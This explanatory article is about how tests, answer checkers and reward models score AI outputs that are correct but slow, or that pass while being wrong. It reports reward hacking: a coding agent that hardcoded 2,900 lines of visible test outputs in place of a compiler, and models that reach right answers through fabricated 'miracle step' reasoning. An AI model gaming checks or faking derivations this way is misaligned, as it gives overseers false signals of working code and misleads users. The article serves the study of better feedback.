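# How feedback judges AI outputs that are correct but inefficient or subtly flawed

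## What feedback has to tell apart

A large language model spends the longest stage of its training learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which leaves it able to continue a document but poor at answering a question. Developers then train the model further, and much of this later training uses feedback. The model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the training procedure makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also use such scores to choose between finished models and to report how good they are.

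A feedback signal is any score, label, comparison or reaction that people use to train, select or evaluate a model's outputs, such as a passed software test or a customer's thumbs-down. If two outputs differ in a way that doesn't change the score, training on that score won't steer the model toward the better one. This hardly matters for outputs that plainly fail, since almost any signal separates a program that crashes from one that runs. The hard cases are outputs that seem to work, such as a program that returns the right answer far too slowly, or one that is right on every input anyone thought to try but wrong on others.

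### From a score to a trained model

Two training schemes account for most of this feedback. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of outputs for the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any output in place of a human judge. Finally, the first model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the first model towards outputs that scored well. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the first model with it. According to *RLNVR* (2025), the early work had raters compare outputs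 because people are better at comparing two options than at giving absolute scores.

This last step trains the model π to maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀), where x is a prompt, y is an output and r is the score. The second term penalises drift from π₀, the model before this step, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same scheme, but r comes from an automatic check instead of a reward model. The check typically returns 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. Many developers also drop the penalty term. For a mathematics problem, a short script extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the known one. For code, the check runs unit tests, which are small programs that call the new code with an input whose correct result the test's author already knows. The model tries each problem several times, and training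 moves it towards the attempts that passed. This cycle repeats over the same problems, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

Practitioners like automatic checks for good reasons. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a program returns the same score every time and uses almost no resources, and that developers can work out what the score pushes the model towards. It advises making tasks checkable wherever possible. Open-ended helpfulness is mostly hard to check with a program, so learned rewards are still in use.

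The signals are based on quite different information. Tests depend only on what the program returns for the inputs someone chose, however well or badly the code is written. A human rater, someone developers pay or ask to score or compare outputs, reads the text, usually in limited time, and may never run the code. A reward model takes in the same text and returns a number. The most common kind, the Bradley-Terry model, predicts which of two outputs a rater would pick.

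An AI judge is a general language model with written instructions to grade or compare outputs. One of the prompts that made the practice popular, from a chat evaluation called MT-Bench, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, and includes an instruction to disregard length. It omits running time, which is reasonable for chat but a problem if someone reuses the prompt for code. Some developers train a model specifically to judge and use its scores as the reward, as *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) does, partly to handle tasks that no rule-based check covers.

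Users differ from raters because they need the output for their own work. They give feedback by reacting to it, such as by rating it, complaining about it, or accepting a suggestion and later rewriting it. They may discover problems no rater could, such as a program taking all night to run, but their feedback can reflect a flaw only if it appears while they can still report it.

### Four programs for one task

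One small programming task, for example, is to return yes if two numbers at different positions in a given list add up to a given target, and no otherwise.

Program A goes through the list once and keeps the numbers it has already passed in a hash set, where looking up a number takes about the same short time however many numbers the set holds. For each number x, it looks up the target minus x before adding x to the set. Its running time is proportional to n, the length of the list.

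Program B compares every number with every later one. It is correct on every list but makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for a list of n numbers. For n = 100,000, that is about 5 billion comparisons, which take 50 seconds at a hundred million a second. Program A needs 100,000 look-ups for the same list.

Program C looks almost the same as Program A, but it puts all the numbers in the set before it looks anything up, so it can pair a number with itself. For the list [3] and target 6, it wrongly returns yes. The bug appears only when the list contains half the target exactly once and no two entries add up to the target. It never appears when the numbers are whole and the target is odd.

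Program D adds the numbers at the two ends of the list and works inward. If the sum is too small, it moves the left end up, and if the sum is too large, it moves the right end down. This is correct and fast on a sorted list. On [4, 1, 3] with target 4, it returns "no", although 1 and 3 add up to 4. All the code that currently calls Program D happens to pass it a sorted list.

| Program | Method | Short tests on sorted lists | What the tests leave out |
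| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | One pass with a hash set | Pass | Nothing that matters here |
| B | Compares every pair | Pass | About 5 billion comparisons at n = 100,000 |
| C | Fills the set first, then looks up | Pass | [3], target 6: wrongly returns yes |
| D | Works inward from both ends | Pass | [4, 1, 3], target 4: wrongly returns no |

Suppose the test suite has four cases: [1, 3, 4] with target 4, [2, 4, 7, 11] with target 11, [1, 2, 5] with target 9, and an empty list. The correct results are yes, yes, no and no. All four programs pass every case, so each receives a reward of 1 under RLVR.

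Program B is an inefficient output, which gives the right result but uses more time, memory, money or text than it needs. A page of explanation in reply to a yes-or-no question is also inefficient. Program C is a subtly flawed output, which has a real error that a quick check or a normal test does not reveal. Program D is a fragile output, which works now but breaks when the inputs or the surrounding code change in ordinary ways. For example, a colleague could break Program D by deleting a sorting step in another file.

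A false positive is a flawed output that the feedback approves. The clearest example is Program C passing its tests. Program B deserves to pass if only correctness matters, but its pass is also a false positive if somebody has to run the code on 100,000 numbers. A false-positive rate therefore means little until someone states which flaws count.

A false negative is a sound output that the feedback rejects. Program A would be one if it returned the value True but the tests looked for the word "yes", in a task that never specified the format. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving model-written code, reports that OpenAI found such tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software repairs. OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

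Kadam takes terms for these qualities from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, and scores correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security separately instead of adding them into one number. This is useful because correct code can still be slow or insecure. On one benchmark of programming problems, GPT-4's code took on average 3.12 times as long to run as the human-written reference solutions. On another, attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that had passed every functional test. Such definite figures come mostly from code and mathematics, where a flaw can be demonstrated. Feedback on essays or advice plausibly misses flaws in the same way, but this is much harder to measure.

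### Unmeasured qualities and mistaken judgments

The four tests gave Programs B and C full marks for different reasons. One is that the tests didn't measure speed. The other is that they missed an error in correctness, which they were meant to measure.

Pass/fail tests on short lists don't measure how fast a program runs on long ones, so Program B would pass a million more of them. It would also pass a much stronger check. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) works with program verification, which certifies that a program is correct for every possible input, not only the sampled ones. Requiring such a proof would stop Program C but not Program B, which is correct for every list. A check can therefore be completely accurate about what it measures and still fail to distinguish A from B.

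Lambert's textbook illustrates RLVR with a function for the Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it) that passes tests at 0, 1 and 10 and earns the full reward. The function computes each number by calling itself for the previous two, which repeats the same work. The tenth number takes 177 calls, and the fiftieth would take about 41 billion, while a simple loop would need about fifty additions. The example works as an illustration of RLVR, but it also shows how easily a slow program can get a perfect score.

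One common description of RLVR is therefore too generous. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names only one failure mode for RLVR, an output that passes the check without being genuinely correct. That doesn't cover Program B, which is genuinely correct. For code, *RLPF* (2026) gives a better account, in which rewards usually separate correct programs from incorrect ones and developers measure efficiency after training, if at all.

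Feedback can fail to measure reasoning in the same way. A model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, but its rule fails on almost every other fraction. Lambert notes that the usual script extracts the final answer regardless of how the model reached it, and that training an outcome reward model, which learns only from final results, does not capture errors in the reasoning either.

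In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a theoretical model to show what happens to qualities that a score leaves out. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so getting more of one attribute eventually requires giving up some of another. They prove that if optimisation settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could reduce it further to gain a little more reward. Their two remedies are to use a reward that can refer to everything the person cares about, and to let the person revise the reward as they see its effects.

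The proof assumes that the reward keeps rising as the attributes it includes improve, but a pass/fail score cannot rise above 1. Once Program B passes, making it slower earns no extra reward, so the prediction for code is milder. Speed depends on the rest of training and may end up poor. Suppose a model gets the double loop of Program B right in 95 attempts out of 100 and the hash-set method right in 85. The double loop then earns more reward on average, and training moves the model towards it, although most users with long lists would want the hash-set method. If all the attempts pass, group-relative training, which scores each attempt against the others at the same problem, does not move the model towards either method.

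Mistaken judgments behave differently, and some are easy to reduce. A rater who overlooks the bug in Program C was looking for bugs and missed one. If each of three raters has a 40% chance of missing it, and they miss it independently, the chance that all three do is about 6%. This benefit depends heavily on independence. Raters who all skim will tend to overlook the same things, and a test suite without the case [3], target 6 returns the same wrong verdict every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses that such errors in tests used for training recur on particular tasks, always reward wrong code, and do not average out. It cites an audit of two public training benchmarks in which 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Generating more candidate programs and keeping one that passes does not help either. Kadam describes earlier work showing that,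 with an imperfect check, false positives survive any amount of resampling.

Training can also make mistakes more frequent, since it searches for whatever scores well. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against ordinary AI judges earned steadily higher scores from the judge used in training, while a stronger judge began to give them lower scores. Gaming means raising the score of a feedback signal without improving the quality it is supposed to measure. A crude example would be a program that stores the four test lists along with their answers. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines a reward as hackable if one way of behaving can earn more reward than another while serving the true goal less well.

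These two problems need different remedies. If the signal leaves out a quality, somebody has to decide to measure it, find a way to do so, and settle how much weight to give it relative to correctness (how many seconds saved would justify one more wrong answer in a thousand?). If the signal misjudges a quality, the standard already exists but has to be applied better, for example with more varied test inputs, or with more time and better tools for raters. Confusing the two problems can do harm. If a speed bonus were added to the four tests above, Program C would score about level with Program A and well ahead of Program B, so the bonus would steer a model towards a fast program that is sometimes wrong over a slow one that is always right.

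It can be hard to tell which kind of miss has occurred. A rater who prefers Program C to Program B may have overlooked C's bug, or may have noticed that B was slow and cared about that. The label records only the winner. *RLBFF* (2025) starts from the problem that human judgments usually come without explicit criteria, while verifiable rewards cover only correctness. It tries to attach stated principles to the judgments. Program D is hard to classify because the answer depends on which lists the task covers. If the program had to work on any list, the tests passed an incorrect program, and one shuffled list would have exposed the error. If it only had to work on sorted lists, Program D is correct, and the tests didn't measure how well it would survive a future change.

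## How tests score code that passes but is flawed

Programs A to D are single functions that can each be tested with a few calls. Coding agents, which are models that read and edit files and run commands, mostly train on larger tasks from the history of open-source projects. Each task pairs a snapshot of a project with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. The tests and the reference fix both come from the developers who originally resolved the issue.

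### From a test run to a training step

In the usual set-up, the agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests. It submits a patch (a set of edits), and a scoring program applies it to a clean copy of the project. The program then runs the tests that failed before the developers' fix and should now pass, along with older tests that should still pass. A patch earns the reward only if it passes every test, with no partial credit.

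*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the people who assemble these tasks check only that the reference fix passes and the original code fails. This ensures that the reward is attainable, but the tests may still fail a different correct fix or pass a wrong one.

The training algorithm then uses the rewards to update the model. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of the group-relative training described earlier, often uses groups of eight attempts. Each attempt gets an advantage of (r − m)/s, where r is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

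Suppose a model attempts the list task eight times and six attempts pass. Of those six, two are fast and correct like Program A, two are slow like Program B, and two have the hidden bug of Program C. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Every passing attempt therefore gets (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58, and each failing attempt gets −1.73.

| Attempts | Reward | Advantage | Reward with a test for the bug | Advantage with that test |
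| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two fast and correct | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Two slow and correct | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Two with a hidden bug | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Two that fail | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.00 |

These scores don't favour the two good programs, and two-thirds of the total upward push goes to slow or buggy ones. Adding a test case with input [3] and target 6 makes the push on the buggy programs negative, but the slow programs still get the same push as the fast ones.

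The advantage a passing program receives also depends on how rare a pass is. If only the two buggy programs had passed, each would have received +1.73. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A wrong verdict therefore affects training only when the attempts at a task receive different rewards.

### Training on tests that let bugs through

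*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured this effect in a real model. The author trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model, on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. In the "leaky" arm, the reward came from the original tests, about three per problem. In the "hardened" arm, about 105 automatically generated tests per problem replaced the originals. Both arms used GRPO with groups of eight, on the same problems, for five runs of 400 steps. The author preregistered the main comparison, fixing the question and the threshold before seeing the data.

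The leaky arm collected 8.37 points more training reward. False positives, which here are programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, made up 8.82% of its attempts. (One passage calls this the share of rewarded attempts, but the paper puts that share at about 15% elsewhere, so 8.82% of all attempts fits better.)

The author checked all 2,821 of these programs and verified 47.57% as wrong, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. In most of the other cases the extra tests were at fault because they rejected sound code, used inputs that the problem didn't allow, required one convention among several, or ran out of time. The verified share started at 68.84% and fell as the author found more of these faults. Counting every failure on a tougher test suite as a bug therefore overstates the number of bugs by a lot.

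The effect on ability was small. On problems outside the training set, the hardened arm finished 0.20 points ahead. The upper confidence bound on that lead was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin set in advance. Five runs per arm can't reliably detect a true gap smaller than 1.5 points, so the weak tests may have done some harm, but they clearly inflated the training score much more than they damaged the model.

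The paper calls this selection rather than learning. The tests seem to have rewarded mistakes that the model already made. False positives were at their long-run level from the first steps of training and stayed there, but they should have become more common if the model had been learning to exploit the weak tests. The author also sampled from untrained models on 11 problems with persistent false positives. On 9 of them, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among samples that passed the weak tests as it was after training.

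Training often had no sound solution to reward. On problems where every passing sample drawn before training had failed the extra tests, only 14.9% of the groups with mixed results contained any sound solution. GRPO cannot move a model towards a program that appears in none of the group's eight attempts.

This interpretation is exploratory, unlike the 0.20-point result, although runs twice as long on two other small models also showed no increase in false positives. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions. A larger model working on a large project has more ways to pass a weak test, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would start to exploit them.

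### Wrong patches in real projects

Rajan (2026) has since slightly lowered the audit result behind the earlier figure of 25–28.5% of tasks accepting a wrong solution. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan had an AI model write patches meant to pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the issue. The first version of the audit reported success on 28.6% of the tasks. Rajan then compared each passing patch with the reference fix, running both where the text differed, and found that the patches for three tasks were correct fixes, which lowered the figure to 22.4%.

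A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, raised the rate to 57.8%, so the rate depends heavily on the attacker. Both attackers also saw part of the reference fix, which a model in training would not see. Behaving differently from the reference isn't always an error. The rates are 8.2% and 21.8% if only differences on inputs mentioned in the issue are counted.

Models that are simply trying to solve the task produce fewer wrong passes. Rajan examined 873 passing solutions from the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference solution on a case the issue described. AI reviewers judged about a third of those to be real mistakes, or 6.9% of all 873. The same procedure gave 5.4% on a second training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% on a sample of solutions released by NVIDIA.

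Zhang and colleagues found a much higher rate of wrong patches in SWE-Gym, another training collection. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches written by a model with 9 billion parameters, they confirmed 26.1% as wrong and left another 37.3% undetermined. They counted a patch as wrong if two AI models judged it wrong and a script showed that it had broken something that worked before. These figures aren't directly comparable with Rajan's, because Rajan looked for departures from the issue and different models wrote the patches. Both studies rely on AI models for nearly all the final verdicts. The estimated share of wrong code among passing patches therefore ranges from about one in forty to at least one in four.

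### What maintainers think of passing code

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, apply a broader standard than its tests. In a March 2026 study, four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and most had already passed the benchmark's tests. Nobody told the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change.

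The organisers also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. To account for this, the organisers divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. After this adjustment, approval was on average 24 points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points before. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

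The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as inconsistent about AI-written changes as about human ones, which is hard to check. The organisers also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Around 85% of the human changes met this standard. The gap was similar, so fussiness over final details doesn't explain most of it.

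Maintainers could reject a change for three main reasons: it failed to resolve the issue or contained a bug, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests should have caught the first two problems, but they never measured code quality. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing changes. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

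The evidence that the gap is widening is weak. Adjusted approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the benchmark when they were released, the difference was only 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is not evidence of a widening gap.

The study is a limited measure of what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise the change after a review. The maintainers had no automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human changes. The study included no model released after Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown. The organisers think that better prompting or a round of feedback might fix many of the faults. That is plausible, but a model that receives full reward as soon as the tests pass gets no such feedback in training.

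### Sound fixes that tests reject

The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one issue. This sample was small and not random, and the results are very different for hard tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit behind the 59.4% figure given earlier. The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, and in another 18.8% they checked for behaviour that was not in the task description. A further 5.1% had other faults.

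One task asks for a change that lets pyreverse, a diagram tool, read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working patch that uses any other name crashes the tests. In another task, the developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

Even if every task outside the audit were sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where that research group publishes its own results on the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and is now labeled "Flawed". The faulty tasks remained even though 93 developers had screened the benchmark, with three people checking each task.

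Strict tests can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the project. An equally good programmer without that memory would probably have failed the tests.

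OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI investigators with a human supervisor found 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers found 249. Some tests were too strict, and others checked too little. The engineers identified checking too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

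Training datasets get less scrutiny than benchmarks and seem to have worse tests. Zhang and colleagues judged 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks and found that 55% had a test that rejects correct fixes. An AI agent confirmed each fault by writing a reasonable alternative fix that the tests rejected, although AI models also decided which fixes were reasonable. In the sample used for training, 74% of the tasks that their model never solved had this fault, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Tasks that developers consider hard because a model never solves them therefore often have bad tests. In one case, adding one sentence to the issue raised the model's passes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

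Under GRPO, a group of eight failures has no effect, so tasks that a model never solves do little harm. The damage comes from tasks where a few attempts happen to match the test. One SWE-Gym task asks for a warning when people use an outdated feature of pandas, a data-analysis library, but doesn't specify the wording. The hidden test passes only if the warning uses the exact sentence that the pandas developers wrote. In one group of eight, every attempt added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. By the GRPO formula, the two that passed get +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58 each, so training pushes the model towards guessing the developers' wording.

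### Visible tests and hidden tests

In all these tasks the agent works without seeing the tests, but in practice developers often give an agent a test suite and let it work until everything passes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such a suite misses. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, whose reference version has about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a full specification and a visible test suite that checks features one at a time. A hidden suite checks the same features in combination and adds no new requirements.

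Nearly all the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, so those tests barely distinguished better programs from worse ones. Scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database could search, join tables and group rows as separate operations, and it passed every visible test. It passed only 35% of the hidden tests because its grouping code could not use columns that came from a join.

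In the most extreme case, the task was to write a C compiler. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The result scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

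The gap between visible and hidden scores tends to grow with program size, although size explains only about a fifth of the variation. The 90th-percentile gap rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines, compared with 100 points among those over 25,000.

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. That seems too strong, because their own inspection found few deliberate exploits like the compiler table and many more programs whose parts didn't work together. An agent that tries honestly but combines features poorly will also show a gap. The gap is better read as the amount by which visible tests overstate how well a program works, whatever the cause.

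### How far better tests help

Removing bad tests seems to improve training. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on 512 original SWE-Gym tasks and on 512 audited ones of similar difficulty, with three runs each. Models trained on the audited set scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. The two groups' results overlapped on each benchmark, but when gains were averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on the originals. Simply dropping the tasks that the model never solved did not produce a similar gain.

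The benefit of catching more wrong patches was less clear. The researchers added 493 new tests to 143 of the audited tasks, which caught about a quarter of the false positives. Training reward fell, but mainly because the new tests rejected patches that the old ones had accepted. In the two runs the researchers could compare, the model passed the new tests only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often. Its benchmark scores didn't change detectably either, but those benchmarks also accept wrong patches, so they can't reliably show whether a model has stopped writing them. Arctic-SWE, a larger project, did report a gain from stronger tests, in single runs on 4,889 tasks.

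Giving an agent more tests has mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests for combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. More tests can't give an agent a skill it lacks, but they help if it could already do the work and had no reason to.

Good tests are also hard to write. Rajan asked an AI model for tests that would catch known wrong patches, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. Adding them unchecked would have replaced false positives with false negatives. An AI judge asked whether a new test blocked a wrong patch was right in only 31 of 61 cases that could be settled by running the code. Generating tests with AI works much better when every test is run on both the reference fix and the wrong patch, and this produced a valid test for 290 of 324 wrong patches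 in one training set.

Repairing a benchmark's tests only covers mistakes somebody has already found. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Rajan then tried to get wrong patches to pass on 100 tasks from the repaired version, and succeeded on 23 of them.

Some qualities need a different kind of measurement. A test with 100,000 numbers and a one-second limit would fail Program B, but any two programs that finish within the second would still get the same score, which is one reason developers experiment with separate rewards for speed. Verbose code that ignores a project's conventions returns the same results as clean code, so adding inputs won't expose it. For that reason, benchmarks such as FrontierCode and SlopCodeBench measure more than correctness. The task description has to mention any new check. A time limit that appears only in the hidden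 tests would reject programs for missing an unstated requirement, which is the fault OpenAI found in 18.8% of the tasks it audited.

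## How graders treat right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Mathematics problems used for training often come with a final answer but no worked solution. An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, usually from a marked box at the end, and normalises it, for example by removing spaces or turning 1/2 into 0.5. It then compares the result with the reference answer as text, as numbers within some tolerance, or with algebra software that tests whether two expressions are equal. The checker ignores the working, so an invalid derivation that reaches the right answer earns the full reward.

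*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors in RLVR. Judged by final answers alone, at least 99% of the mathematics solutions that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86–93% of correct answers on average. Differences in notation caused many of the wrong rejections. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

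The results look worse if a good output must also have a valid derivation. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that finds the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and writes "4pi". The correct formula, πr², also gives 4π, but only because the radius is 2. A checker that compares only answers accepts the response. The rule-based checker in the example rejects it only because it can't read "4pi" as 4π. Human annotators found that 16.98% of responses to 2,500 science and engineering prompts combined a correct answer with a flawed derivation.

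### A correct answer from nowhere

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a model's full solution to a harder problem. The task is to find every pair of functions f and g, from positive integers to positive integers, such that every n satisfies f^k(n) + g^m(n) = f(n + 1) − g(n + 1) + 1. Here k is g(n) + 1, m is f(n), and f^k means applying f k times. The only such pair is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, and a complete solution has to prove that no other pair works.

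The model first tries f(n) = n with g(n) = n, which fails at n = 1, and then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, which also fails. Under the heading "Try a different approach", it substitutes the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checks n = 1, gets 2 = 2, and accepts the pair as a solution. To show that there are no others, it puts the same pair back into the equation, miscalculates f²(n) as n² instead of n, and gets n² + 1 = n + 1. Since this is false for some n, it concludes that its pair is the only solution. If that calculation were right, it would rule out the pair the model had just accepted. An answer checker would still give the response full marks because the final pair is correct.

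Mang and colleagues call the unexplained jump a miracle step. Annotators found 131 flaws of six kinds in solutions from a small model trained on final answers, and 21 of them were miracle steps. The most common kind, with 34 cases, was an operation whose conditions the model had not checked, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 15 were slips that did not change the final answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|.

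Miracle steps are more worrying because the model may have already known the answer. When the researchers asked it for final answers without any working, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. In a competition whose answers run from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the correct answer 6.4% of the time. Memorisation would explain this result, but the evidence is a correlation.

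Larger models make the same kinds of mistake. The researchers picked 32 questions on which every correct answer from the small model had unsound reasoning, and found flaws in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Because the questions were selected this way, these rates don't show how often larger models make these mistakes in general. Lucky answers are even more likely on multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) note this risk in *Gazal-R1* for a medical model they trained on such questions.

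### Random errors and repeatable errors

A simple noise model shows how grading errors affect training. Let ρ+ be the chance that the grader accepts a wrong output, and ρ− the chance that it rejects a right one. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, a right output earns 1 − ρ− on average and a wrong one earns ρ+, so the gap between them is 1 − ρ+ − ρ−. If ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, right outputs earn 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, which leaves a gap of 0.7 instead of 1. Training still favours right outputs, but the signal is weaker. At a gap of zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero it favours wrong outputs.

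Models can sometimes learn from very noisy rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a gap of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% without the noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on only 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

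The formula also assumes that the grader's chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the output is right or wrong. Suppose instead that one in ten wrong attempts uses a trick that always passes, and the other nine always fail. The false-positive rate is still 0.1 and the calculated gap is still 0.7, but the trick gets a reward of 1 every time, while a right answer gets only 0.8 on average. Training will therefore make the trick more common, which will raise the false-positive rate.

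Gupta and Joshi report an extreme case on arithmetic tasks, where a checker that also rewarded responses for containing the word "python" reduced the model's accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The model did not learn to use a similar trigger that worked only half the time. Errors can also recur without spreading, as with the leaky test suites in the previous section.

Training on other problems may or may not discourage an invalid derivation. A model that uses the circumference formula to find a circle's area gets the right number only when the radius is 2, so training on other problems will discourage the mistake. But a model that recalls a memorised answer will be right every time that problem appears, whatever reasoning it writes before the answer.

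### Grading the steps

Process verification checks the steps of a solution as well as its final result. Wang and colleagues credit the approach to Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023). In its basic form, people label each step as right or wrong, and a process reward model learns to predict the labels. The model then estimates the probability that each step of a new solution is right. Developers can combine these estimates into a reward by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. Three steps rated 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10 would get a reward of 0.093 or 0.10, so one bad step makes the reward low even if the answer is correct.

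Labelling steps by hand is slow, so a later method, Math-Shepherd, continues a solution many times from a given step and rates the step by how often the continuations reach the correct answer. This saves labour, but the rating again depends on final answers, so an invalid step can still get a good rating if the model recalls the answer afterwards. Models can also learn to write in a style that a process reward model rates highly. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 43% of the reward a model had gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses.

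Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a separate marking scheme, or rubric, for each problem, then trained a model with 4 billion parameters to score solutions against the rubrics from 0 to 10. The trained model detected flawed derivations better than an existing process reward model, with an F1 score of 0.69 against 0.38. F1 combines the share of flawed derivations a method finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions that reached the right answer and received full marks had flawed reasoning.

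They then trained one model on the rubric scores and another on final answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, they measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and sound reasoning. The rate was 62.6% for the rubric-trained model and 26.7% for the other. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer. Gemini also judged the final results, which could favour a model trained on its own rubrics, though a manual check found no such preference. The study didn't test whether grading by Gemini without rubrics would have worked just as well.

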